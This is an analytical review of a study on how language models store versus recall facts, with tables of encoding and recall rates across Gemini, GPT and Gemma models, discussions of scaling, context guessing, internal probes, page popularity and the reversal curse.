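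Graders who agree may both be wrong, because they can make the same mistake. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI choose the better of two responses. The models were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and all three erred together 7.7 times as often as independent graders would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that different models' errors are correlated, and more strongly when the models are accurate.

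Judging which of two responses is better is harder than checking a name against a reference answer, so these figures don't apply directly to the study. They do show that 98.2% agreement doesn't mean 98.2% accuracy. Human checks are better evidence of accuracy. When Wei and colleagues read 300 answers marked by the original SimpleQA grader, they disagreed with only two marks. That grader used a different model and an earlier prompt, but a similar hand check of a random sample from WikiProfile would be an easy way to measure the accuracy of the study's grader.

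### Facts without a gradable answer

When all eight answers to a question are labeled "partially correct" or "other", the question has no grade. The researchers tried three ways of handling this. The strictest drops a fact if any of its six questions has no grade. The one they adopted groups the questions into three pairs (storage, direct and reverse) and drops a fact only if both questions in a pair have no grade. A fact can therefore count as known based on fewer than four questions. The most lenient method keeps the pairs but gives each partially correct answer a weight of 0.51, just enough for a question with only partially correct answers to pass.

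| Model and rule | Facts dropped | Encoded | Recall failures without thinking | Recall failures with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, strictest | 5.2% | 98.3% | 26.1% | 11.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, adopted | 1.3% | 98.1% | 25.8% | 10.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, most lenient | 0.2% | 98.2% | 24.0% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5, strictest | 6.8% | 95.9% | 34.2% | 12.4% |
| GPT-5, adopted | 1.6% | 95.3% | 33.7% | 12.2% |
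| GPT-5, most lenient | 0.4% | 95.7% | 32.4% | 11.3% |

(The column without thinking is the sum of two profiles, and the facts dropped include the few that were known without being encoded.)

The choice among the three rules changes the leading models' recall failure rates by at most about two percentage points. It matters more for the weakest model, the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3. For that model, the strictest rule drops 46% of the facts and the adopted rule drops 10%, and the share of facts counted as stored ranges from 14% to 22% depending on the rule.

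## Reading the results for the thirteen models

The table gives the results for eight of the thirteen models as percentages of all tested facts, except the few that Calderon and colleagues dropped because they had no usable grade. The number after "Gemma 3" is the model's parameter count in billions.

| Model | Encoded | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
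| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 4.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 | 35.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 |

(The three recall columns add up to "Encoded", apart from rounding. The profile left out, inference without encoding, covers at most 1% of facts for these models.)

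### Where the headline figures come from

The failure rate without thinking is the sum of "recall with thinking" and "recall failure". This is $14.9+10.9=25.8\%$ for Gemini 3 Pro and 33.7% for GPT-5, which are the ends of the study's 26–34% range. With thinking on, only the recall failures remain, at 10.9% for Gemini 3 Pro and 12.2% for GPT-5. Both of these figures are slight underestimates because of how the profiles are defined.

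Dividing these shares of all tested facts by the encoded share shows how often a model fails to recall what it has stored. This hardly changes the figures for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 but greatly raises them for small models. Gemma 3 1B fails to recall 13.0% of all tested facts, close to GPT-5's 12.2%, only because it has stored so few. It fails on 91% of its stored facts even with thinking, compared with 13% for GPT-5.

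| Model | Stored facts missed without thinking | Stored facts missed with thinking | Recall failures as a share of errors left with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26% | 11% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 35% | 13% | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39% | 19% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31% | 21% | 83% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53% | 41% | 58% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63% | 51% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 76% | 67% | 34% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 94% | 91% | 13% |

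The headline figures describe two models, and some other strong models do worse. In their blog post, Calderon and colleagues also count Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash as frontier models. Gemini 3 Flash did about as well as Gemini 3 Pro, failing to recall 24.0% of the facts without thinking and 11.4% with it. But Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to recall 18.1% with thinking, and GPT-5.2 falls outside all three headline ranges. The headline figure of 11–12% is therefore closer to the study's best result than to a typical result for a leading model.

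### How much of the remaining error is recall failure

The last column of the second table gives recall failures as a share of the facts that a model gets wrong even with thinking. For GPT-5.2 this is $17.6/(17.6+6.8)$, or 72%, which matches the paper's figure of more than 70%. For Gemini 3 Pro it is 87%. Without thinking, the shares rise to 82% and 93%.

This number is the share of a model's errors that are recall failures, not how often the model is wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro has almost the same share as Gemini 3 Pro, at 88%, but with thinking it gets 20.6% of the facts wrong, compared with 12.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. The share can also be lower because a model stores fewer facts. GPT-5.2 has more recall failures than GPT-5, but they make up a smaller part of its errors because it is also missing more facts.

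In the Gemma family, recall failures outnumber encoding failures only at 27 billion parameters. Two-thirds of the errors by the 4B model, which can run on a laptop, involve facts it has not stored, even though the researchers chose facts models were likely to know. The study's title calls recall the bottleneck, which is true only of the larger models.

### Newer models do not always score higher

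GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5 but encoded fewer of the facts (92.1% against 95.3%) and recalled fewer directly. With more than 2,000 facts, chance alone would rarely produce an encoding gap that large. GPT-4.1, which is older than both, encoded as many facts as GPT-5 and recalled four percentage points more directly. GPT-5 recalled more than GPT-4.1 only with thinking on.

The three models rank in the same order on an independent test. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) scored 201 models on about 1,300 closed-book questions, ranging from common knowledge to the specialities of little-known computer scientists. GPT-4.1 scored 77.2% and GPT-5 without thinking 75.8%, while the releases from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 scored between 68% and 72%. Li counts refusals as misses, so more frequent refusals could explain the drop on that test. They are unlikely to explain it on WikiProfile, which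 leaves refusals out of the grade. The decline in GPT-5.2 is probably real, since it appears on two tests with different questions and scoring rules.

The cause of the lower score is harder to establish. Li uses the scores to estimate each model's size, and suggests that the releases from 5.1 to 5.4 are similar in size. But the estimates have a margin of about a factor of three in either direction, and OpenAI doesn't publish the true figures. Different training text or a change in post-training could also have lowered the score.

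Google's models showed the opposite pattern, improving mainly in recall. Gemini 2.5 Pro had already stored 97.5% of the facts, so Gemini 3 Pro could add little. The share of facts that the model got wrong even with thinking fell from 20.6% to 12.5%, and 7.2 of those 8.1 points came from fewer recall failures. That is a 39% drop in errors on WikiProfile, and other closed-book tests show similar improvements. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) reports 35% fewer errors on its own questions. On SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, accuracy rose from 54.5% to 72.1%, or 39% fewer errors.

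The other two tests cannot show whether Gemini 3 Pro stored more facts or recalled more of them. On WikiProfile, the gain was almost entirely in recall, so a developer can evidently improve recall a good deal while storage hardly changes. Google hasn't said how large either model is, so we don't know whether size contributed to the gain.

### Does a larger model recall better?

In their blog post, Calderon and colleagues write that scaling helps storage "more than it improves what the model can access". The paper makes the stronger claim that a larger size alone "does not necessarily improve" recall. *When a Model Gets a Fact Wrong*, a commentary on the study, goes further: "Scaling parameters fixes storage, but cannot fix access." The evidence for all three statements comes from the Gemma 3 family.

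From 1B to 27B, encoding failures fall from 85% of the facts to 23%, so larger models store more facts. Recall may be improving too, even though recall failures rise from 13% to 33% at 12B and then stay about level. A model can only have a recall failure on a fact it has stored, and larger models can't yet reliably recall many of the additional facts they store.

The share of stored facts that the models recalled directly improved from 6% at 1B to 24%, 37% and then 47% at 27B. With thinking allowed, it rose from 10% to 59%. Between 12B and 27B, the encoded share and the directly recalled share each grew by 12.6 percentage points.

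The rise from 6% to 47% may understate the improvement, because the 27B model's stored facts probably include many obscure ones that the 1B model never stored, and those should be harder to recall. But the rule that a model must pass all four closed-book questions makes the rise look steeper. If passing one question were independent of passing the others, a model that passed each question half the time would know only 6% of its stored facts, and one that passed each question 83% of the time would know 47%. The real questions are not independent, so the change per question lies somewhere between a rise from 6% to 47% and a rise from 50% to 83%. Google also trained the larger Gemma models on more text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

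The study's other models can serve as a further check, which the researchers don't discuss. Google and OpenAI sell lighter versions of their main models, called "Flash" and "mini". The companies don't publish the models' sizes, but the lighter versions are presumably smaller.

| Lighter and heavier model | Encoded | Encoded facts recalled directly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B and 27B | 14.3% and 76.4% | 6% and 47% |
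| GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 | 83.8% and 95.6% | 49% and 69% |
| GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 | 82.8% and 95.3% | 53% and 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | 91.1% and 97.5% | 49% and 68% |
| Gemini 3 Flash and Pro | 97.2% and 98.1% | 75% and 74% |

In the first four pairs, the larger model leaves about 72% fewer facts unstored, and its failure rate on the facts it has stored is a quarter (GPT-5) to 44% (Gemma) lower. So the blog post's comparison holds if "more" refers to the proportion of failures removed, because larger models remove a greater proportion of storage failures than of recall failures. The commentary's claim that size cannot fix access does not hold. Nor does Calderon's remark to VentureBeat that neither a larger model nor more data helps once the facts are encoded, at least as a general rule.

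The results for the two Gemini 3 models fit the paper's more careful wording. Pro recalled no larger a share of its stored facts than Flash did, so a larger model doesn't always recall better. Once a model has stored 98% of the facts in a test, making it larger can hardly improve its storage score. The Gemma results don't show whether greater size would improve recall in the leading models, because the Gemma models are much weaker.

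### What other research finds about size

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) asked 16 open models, ranging from 270 million to 72 billion parameters, short factual questions. They then supplied the first token of the right answer to see which errors this hint corrected. In all but the three weakest models, it corrected 40–50% of the errors, regardless of model size. Sok and colleagues consider this consistent with the finding that recall is the limit.

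The hint results agree only in part. The hint corrected a constant share of errors, but larger models made fewer errors, so the number it corrected fell with size. It raised accuracy by roughly 15 to 25 percentage points in the smallest model of each family but by only 10 to 13 in the largest. Some of the corrected errors were not recall failures, because a model told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" may guess Paris without having stored the fact.

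Two larger studies found that closed-book performance improves steadily with size. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then checked whether the references were real, accurate and relevant. For 16 models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters, they fitted the formula

$$\text{quality}=\sigma(1.48\log_{10}P+0.46\log_{10}S-5.19),$$

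where $P$ is the number of parameters in billions, $S$ is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and $\sigma$ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. The formula accounts for about 60% of the variation. By its coefficients, making a model ten times larger helps as much as choosing a topic with about 1,600 times as many publications.

The larger models also reached more obscure work. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, while for the 405B version the median was 806. (Smith co-founded the service that checked the references. The other four authors reviewed a sample and found no fake that it had passed as real.)

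Li found that accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size, across 93 open models from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy was also still improving in newer models. On the second-hardest of seven groups of questions, GPT-5 scored 43.9% and the later GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%. The near-complete storage that Calderon and colleagues measured is therefore not evidence that models are running out of facts to learn.

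However, neither study separates storage from recall. A larger model that stores more facts will answer more questions even if it recalls the same fraction of them. These results therefore show that size still matters for factual accuracy, but not whether it improves storage or recall. The WikiProfile comparisons are better evidence on that question, although they cover fewer models.

Li also found that among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer ones were not measurably more accurate than older ones of the same size. Accuracy at a given size should have risen if developers had found ways to recover many of the facts that models store but can't recall, so the problem may not be easy to fix. Some newer models refuse more often, though, which lowers their scores and could hide part of a gain.

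### Models that the study did not test

All thirteen models Calderon and colleagues tested come from Google and OpenAI, which have both since replaced their leading models. No one seems to have published WikiProfile results for the newer models, although the benchmark is public.

Scores on other tests are a poor substitute for the study's measurements. On Li's questions, GPT-5.5 got 82.6%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 80.5%, xAI's Grok-4 got 76.6% and Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Max got 71.0%. These scores suggest that leading models from other companies answer about as many factual questions as the ones in the study, but a model that scores 80% could have missed the rest mostly because it lacks the facts or mostly because it fails to recall them.

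A single score can be misleading, as the results for Claude Opus 4.8 show. The model scored 61.9% on the same test, below older versions of Opus, and Li attributes the decline mainly to more frequent refusals. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) reports results for the same model on 1,094 questions about little-known subjects, with answers sorted into complete, partial and failed recall. Recall failed on only 5% of the questions but was complete on just 44%. Size made a large difference on this test too. Open models with under 10 billion parameters averaged 5% complete recall, while the best one with over a trillion reached 52%. Even on this test, an incomplete answer could mean that the model had never stored the missing part or that it had failed to recall it.

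## Checking that a fact counted as stored really is stored

The 95–98% figure comes from two tasks in which the model first reads the Wikipedia text leading up to the answer. This text has a median length of 100 words, so it can contain many clues, and Calderon and colleagues kept only facts for which it allows one correct answer. A model might therefore infer or guess the missing name without having stored the fact, which would raise the storage figure. If the model then failed a closed-book question about the same fact, the researchers would count this as a recall failure, although the model had never stored the fact.

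### How much the context gives away

A question with only one correct answer can still have many plausible ones. To a model that had stored nothing about the basketball coach Adrian Griffin, hundreds of American cities would be plausible as the place where he grew up. Many names would also be plausible for the bassist of Love and Money, since nothing in the passage hints at his name.

Other contexts give away much more. The prompt that tests difficulty accepts the stadium in Athens and the actor on "Thriller". Yet a model could infer the first modern Olympics from general knowledge about the Games, and Vincent Price would be a good guess for a horror actor even if the model had never come across the song. Two more examples come from the prompt that tests for a unique answer, so the later difficulty check might have rejected them:

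- A passage on the novelist Andrea Barrett says that one of her books was a finalist for a 2003 award. It has already mentioned her National Book Award, so the Pulitzer Prize for Fiction is an obvious candidate.
- A passage on the country singer Mark Collie says that sixteen of his singles have charted, and the answer is "Hot Country Songs". The genre nearly settles it.

These examples show the standard that Gemini 2.5 Pro applied when it selected facts, not how common such facts are in the benchmark.

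### What the researchers' safeguards rule out

Calderon and colleagues' precautions only partly answer this objection. Gemini removed answers it judged guessable, but it could see the right answer, which makes it hard to tell how guessable that answer is. The researchers also didn't test the passages on a model known to lack the facts.

Switching thinking off rules out long inferences, but a model can still make short ones. For example, it can combine "country singer" and "charted on" while computing the next token, without writing out any steps.

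The stable results at a threshold of 0.99 rule out luck, but not a guess the model makes every time. For example, a model that infers the Pulitzer Prize from the context will probably do so in all eight answers.

Thinking helped models much less with facts they had failed to supply in context, which seems to support the storage test. But guessing could produce the same pattern, because an answer that is easy to infer from a passage may also be easy to infer after some thinking.

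### How far guessing could change the figures

Suppose that a model has really stored a share $s$ of the facts, and that it guesses the answer from the context for a share $g$ of the rest. The study would then report an encoded share of

$$e=s+(1-s)g,\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\frac{e-g}{1-g}.$$

The table applies this to two models. The column on recall failures assumes that GPT-5 really had stored every fact it recalled directly.

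| Unstored facts guessed from context | GPT-5: facts really stored | GPT-5: stored but not recalled without thinking | Gemma 3 27B: facts really stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.3% | 33.7% | 76.4% |
| 10% | 94.8% | 33.2% | 73.8% |
| 25% | 93.7% | 32.1% | 68.5% |
| 50% | 90.6% | 29.0% | 52.8% |

Correcting for guesses barely changes GPT-5's storage figure, because a model that has stored nearly all the facts has few left to guess. Even if GPT-5 could guess half of the facts it hasn't stored, its figure would fall by less than five percentage points. Under the same assumption, the figure for Gemma 3 27B would fall by almost 24 points, so the objection about guessing matters more for medium-sized models than for the headline finding.

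Two of the study's results suggest that $g$ isn't extremely high. Gemma 3 1B supplied the answer for only 14.3% of the facts, including any it had stored, so a weak model can't guess most of the answers from the passages. A stronger model has more background knowledge and would guess better, but probably not well enough to overturn the result. Without the passage, GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of its encoded facts, or 79% of all the facts tested. If all its other encoded facts were guesses, it would have had to correctly guess about 78% of the facts it lacked, which is hard to believe when the answers include so many names, dates and quantities.

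Even in that extreme case, GPT-5 would have failed to recall about 17% of all the facts without thinking, all of them because of the reverse questions. (Some direct questions contain clues of their own, so 79% isn't a strict minimum.)

### Tests that would measure guessing

No one seems to have published a direct measurement of $g$ for WikiProfile. The simplest way to get one would be to test a model on facts newer than its training data. For example, one of the study's prompts contains a passage about a Bering Air flight that crashed in Alaska on 6 February 2025, which ends before giving the type of aircraft, a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan EX. A model trained only on earlier text can't have stored this fact, so if it gives the right aircraft, it has inferred the answer, perhaps from information about what small Alaskan airlines fly. The share of such facts that the model gets right is an estimate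 of $g$.

WikiProfile's question about the fossil "Apex" is of this kind for older models, but researchers would need more such questions. They would also have to leave a margin around each model's stated cutoff date, because later stages of training can add newer text.

Invented facts offer another test. If someone replaced Mark Collie with an imaginary country singer and the model still answered "Hot Country Songs", it would have guessed the answer from the genre. The same change to the Griffin passage should produce a variety of cities. *FictionalQA* (2025) reports a related experiment with whole invented documents, in which models almost never reproduced the last 50 tokens of a document unless they had trained on it. This is only partly reassuring, because 50 exact tokens are far harder to guess than one name.

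Models sometimes claim to recognise invented people, which shows why a control group is useful. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) tested whether models recognised real public figures and invented people. Gemini 3.8 Flash claimed to recognise 98.8% of the real figures, but also 19.9% of the invented people. The false-recognition rate was 14.5% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 5.1% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. These rates measure claims of familiarity rather than completion of facts, so they don't carry over to WikiProfile.

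Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem with vocabulary in *Knowing Without Naming*. They gave open models a definition and asked them to pick the matching word from four options. To test how much the definition alone could explain, they replaced the right word with a wrong one that also suited the definition. Models chose this decoy 28–41% of the time. They chose the right word 48–61 percentage points more often than the decoy, so the definition explains only part of their success. Sok and colleagues used a similar control, comparing their first-token hints with the beginnings of equally likely wrong answers. Such controls rule out some explanations but not all. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that theirs can't distinguish retrieving a word from searching for one that fits the clues.

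### Checking against the training data

When a model's training data is public, researchers can check whether it contains a given fact. Joo, Kim and colleagues did this in *MAPLE* (2026) for OLMo 2, an open family of models. They took 3,254 facts from a 2022 copy of Wikipedia and looked for sentences that stated each one. They searched the training data for exact copies of those sentences and confirmed that 1,303 of the facts were there. The others may still appear in different words. As Joo and colleagues point out, finding a fact in the data shows only that the model had a chance to learn it.

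A stronger but expensive test is to remove a text from the training data and train the model again. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues ran this test on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025). They found training texts for which a model, given the first 25 tokens, produced the next 25 exactly. They then deleted every exact copy of these texts and trained new models from scratch, which still completed about 40% of the deleted texts.

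This result weakens the case for treating completion as proof of storage less than it first seems to. Many of the deleted texts had near-duplicates or overlapping fragments elsewhere in the data, and others followed simple patterns such as counting. When Liu and colleagues also removed partial matches, the rate fell to about 1%. A model that learned a fact from a near-duplicate of the Wikipedia passage has still learned the fact, so the 40% matters more for copyright disputes than for the storage figure.

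The texts in such experiments also differ from encyclopedia facts. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the experiment on a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, and many of the memorized texts were software licences and other boilerplate. A closer test would remove every statement of a particular fact from the training text and then run the completion task. *LMEnt* (2025) provides a set of open models trained on English Wikipedia and a record of 7.3 million places where the text mentions particular entities. Researchers could use this record to find and withhold every passage that links Love and Money to Bobby Paterson. The models are small, so the result would be only a rough guide to GPT-5.

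### Looking for stored facts inside the model

Without using an informative passage, *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) examined whether a model's internal state contains more knowledge than its answers show. It tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, products' makers, musicians' record labels and books' authors.

For each question, the researchers drew 1,000 answers from the model, had another language model grade them, and added the correct answer if it hadn't come up. They scored every candidate in several ways. The *external* scores use only the probabilities the model assigns to its output, such as the probability of generating the answer, or of outputting "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The *internal* score comes from a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the numbers inside the network while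 the model processes the question and a candidate answer. They trained the probe on about 2,000 other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones.

They measured knowledge by pairing each correct candidate with each incorrect one and counting how often the correct one scored higher:

$$K=\frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer}}.$$

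One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" only 0.012. There were two correct candidate answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. The correct answer had the higher probability of being generated in three pairs and the higher "True" score in five. The probe scored the correct answer higher in all eight, although Gemma never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

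On average, $K$ was 40% higher with the probe than with the best external score. This gap is relative, so if the external score ranked half the pairs correctly, the probe would rank 70% correctly. It doesn't mean that 40% of the facts were hidden in the models, and it can't be compared directly with the 26–34% of facts that leading models fail to recall. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

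For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never gave it in 1,000 attempts. The share was 7.2% when counting only the cases where the model also assigned the correct answer a probability below 1%. An answer that never appears in 1,000 independent draws probably has less than a 0.3% chance of appearing in any one of them, so sampling more answers would be a poor way to recover these facts.

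Choosing the answer the probe scored highest out of the 1,000 raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. If the 1,000 had always included the correct answer, accuracy would have reached 32.0%.

These results support the later study because they show, without relying on 100 words of context, a gap between what a model contains and what it outputs. The support isn't fully independent, as Gekhman, Ben-David and Ofek worked on both studies. The earlier study also tested much smaller models than GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, which Gekhman and colleagues attribute to the amount of computation the method needs.

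### What a probe can and cannot show

A probe might also succeed for the wrong reasons. Many earlier studies tested whether a probe could tell true statements from false ones. Gekhman and colleagues point out that a probe could do this by detecting the model's uncertainty, and that knowing an answer is wrong doesn't mean knowing the right one, so they had the probe rank many answers to a single question.

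A probe could also favour the correct answer just because it names a real person, even if the model hasn't stored the fact. When a model doesn't know whom someone married, some of its 1,000 guesses may be names that belong to nobody in particular, while the correct answer, which the researchers added from a database, belongs to a real and usually documented person. Adding the spouses of other people in the database as incorrect candidates would test this.

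Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, raise a broader doubt. They took true and false statements and altered them with typing errors, stray punctuation, unusual word order or translation into French and Spanish. They then trained and tested probes on the altered statements, so that a drop in accuracy wouldn't just reflect a difference between the training and test text. On simple, unaltered statements, three methods separated true from false almost perfectly in Llama 3.1 8B, scoring a random true statement above a random false one at least 96% of the time.

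This accuracy fell as the statements became less like text the model would expect. The decline appeared in all four model families. It was steepest in the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, and slight in Gemma 3 4B. For the open OLMo models, the researchers also counted how often the statements' word sequences occurred in the training data, and reached the same conclusion. They infer that the models' knowledge is itself shallow and depends on familiar wording.

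The evidence allows a milder reading. A typing error in a name may stop the model from identifying the person, but failing to read a statement is weak evidence about what the model has stored. Familiarity can't be the whole explanation either, because translation lowered accuracy sharply without making the text less expected. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that some of their alterations are unnatural. Ordinary rewording made no significant difference on WikiProfile.

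*Inside-Out* used one normal wording for each question and compared answers to that same wording, so this work doesn't refute it. But the work does suggest that the probe might have found less hidden knowledge if the questions had contained misspellings or been in French. A probe's measure of storage therefore depends on the prompt. Calderon and colleagues cite Haller's paper among their reasons for doubting internal methods and testing behaviour instead. They also suggest that what looks like hidden knowledge may be knowledge that the right context can bring out.

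### What "stored" means when behaviour defines it

The study's definition of "encoded" doesn't specify the form in which the weights hold the information. A model that had learned which chart Mark Collie's singles appeared on would meet the definition, but so would a model that had learned only which chart country singles usually appear on, and nothing about Collie.

The difference is one of degree, and researchers could measure it by asking how much the identity of the subject contributes to the answer. With an open model, they could compare the probability of the object after the real passage with its probability after a version about an invented subject:

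$$\Delta=\log_2\frac{p(\text{object}\mid\text{real passage})}{p(\text{object}\mid\text{passage with an invented subject})}.$$

Suppose the probability of "Wichita" is 0.002 for an imaginary coach and 0.5 for Griffin. The difference is about 8 bits, which must have come from what the model learned about Griffin. If "Hot Country Songs" has a probability of 0.6 for an imaginary singer and 0.8 for Collie, the difference is only 0.4 bits. The study counts both facts as encoded, but the evidence that the model has stored the second is very weak.

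A wrong classification could lead developers to choose the wrong fix. If a model has only guessed Collie's chart, training it to recall the fact more reliably would teach it something new. The 95–98% is best read as the share of these facts that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro can supply when prompted with a suitable passage. Most of those facts are probably stored in the stronger sense too, but finding out how many still requires a test on facts the models couldn't have seen.

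## Finding where recall fails: rare facts and reversed questions

Without thinking, GPT-5 fails to recall about a third of the facts, and a developer who wants to fix this needs to know which ones. Calderon and colleagues found that, among the facts each model had encoded, models recall those from little-read Wikipedia pages less often than those from popular pages. Models also answer reverse questions less reliably than direct ones. Both differences are real, but the researchers have weaker support for their explanation of the second.

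### Rare facts

The researchers ranked Wikipedia pages by views between February 2023 and June 2025, then compared facts from the least-viewed fifth with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed pages, a gap of 5 percentage points. It directly recalled 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least-viewed pages and 84.6% of those from the most-viewed pages, a gap of 21 points. The pattern is the same in the other leading models, where the recall gap is often above 25 points.

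The recall figures cover only encoded facts because a model can't recall what it hasn't stored. If they covered all facts, a model that had stored fewer rare facts would seem worse at recalling them. Multiplying the encoding rate by the recall rate gives the share of all facts in each group that the model both stores and recalls.

| Gemini 3 Pro without thinking, per 100 facts | Most-viewed pages | Least-viewed pages |
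|---|---|---|
| Not encoded | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Encoded but not recalled | 15.3 | 34.7 |
| Recalled directly | 84.2 | 59.8 |

If Gemini 3 Pro recalled its stored rare facts as well as its popular ones, it would directly recall 79.9% of the rare group instead of 59.8%. So recall accounts for about 20 of the 24 points between the groups, and storage for about 4. Even if the model had correctly guessed half of the facts it lacked on the storage test, the gap in recall would still be about 18 points.

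In proportional terms, though, popularity matters more for storage than for recall. A fact from a little-read page is about eleven times as likely to be missing from the model as one from a popular page, but only 2.4 times as likely to be unrecalled once stored. The first ratio is rough because only about two popular facts were missing. Since storage is close to 100%, even this large proportional difference amounts to only a few percentage points.

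The storage test is easier than the knowledge test, so a model that had learned a fact only faintly might pass the first and fail the second. The results therefore fit two explanations. The model may have stored rare facts as firmly as popular ones but have trouble recalling them, or it may have stored them less firmly. Under either explanation, the model has at least faintly stored the fact in most of its failures on rare facts. But if rare facts are stored less firmly, training on more text that states them should help, a remedy the researchers play down.

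### Small models and the limits of page views

In ten of the thirteen models, popularity makes a much larger difference to recall than to storage. The exceptions are the Gemma 3 models with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters. These models leave many facts unstored, so storage can differ widely between rare and popular facts. But they directly recall so few of the facts they have stored that recall can't differ as much. The few rare facts a small model has stored are also probably the ones its training text repeated most, so they may be unusually easy to recall. The older view that rare facts are simply missing still fits these models fairly well.

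Page views only roughly indicate how often the training text states a fact, because a popular page can contain obscure details and a fact from a rarely read page may appear widely elsewhere on the web. Calderon and colleagues call page views a "reasonable but imperfect proxy" and expect a more direct measure to show stronger trends. That is plausible, since random measurement error usually weakens a trend. But popular pages may also differ from unpopular ones in subject matter or in the kind of answer, and the comparison doesn't adjust for that.

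He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, used a more direct measure. They indexed the 11 terabytes of public training text behind the OLMo models and counted how often each entity's known English names appeared. About two-thirds of the entities occurred fewer than 1,000 times, and about 5% occurred more than 100,000 times. Counting the documents that mention both entities in a fact, as Kandpal and colleagues did, comes closer to counting facts than counting names does. Google and OpenAI don't publish their training text, so outsiders can't make these counts for Gemini or GPT-5. But outsiders could run WikiProfile on the OLMo models and compare their recall with the actual counts.

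### The reversal curse as first reported

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the problem with reversed facts in *The Reversal Curse*. They made up celebrities and fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about them. The name always came before the description for 30 facts, and after it for another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings that kept the same order.

When a test prompt followed the training order, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right name 96.7% of the time and the right description, which is harder to match exactly, 50.0% of the time. When the prompt reversed the order, the model scored 0.1% or less.

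Given a description, the model assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the training set. Larger models, more data and extra examples of facts in both orders didn't help. Yet models can easily reverse a fact that is in the prompt, so they can infer "B is A" from "A is B".

A test with facts about real people gave a less extreme result. GPT-4 could name the parents of famous people 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 parent-child pairs. When the researchers gave it the parent and asked for the child, it succeeded for 33% of those pairs, even though it needed only one right answer in ten attempts. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name him when given her name. The paper's abstract compares 79% with 33%, but the 33% covers only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in the other direction, so the comparison for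 the same pairs is 100% with 33%.

Berglund and colleagues treat this result as tentative, because they couldn't see GPT-4's training text and OpenAI may have trained it to withhold personal information. Llama models without such training showed the same imbalance.

They suggest that training on "A is B" rewards predicting B after A but not A after B. If so, models should do better on facts that the training text states in both orders. Controlled experiments in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) support this. Models that had seen facts in both orders were almost equally accurate in the two directions.

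Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the reversal curse persists even with trillions of training tokens because of Zipf's law, under which a few items are very common and most are rare. A fact that appears in only a few documents may never appear in the opposite order. If so, the gap between direct and reverse questions should be widest for rare facts. Calderon and colleagues report their results for popularity and direction separately, but anyone could use their public benchmark to check this.

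### Reverse questions on WikiProfile

Twelve of the thirteen models, all but Gemini 2.5 Flash, recalled fewer of their stored facts on reverse questions than on direct ones. GPT-5 recalled 74% on reverse questions and 82.9% on direct ones. This gap is far smaller than the one for invented celebrities, probably because many of these facts appear on the web in both orders.

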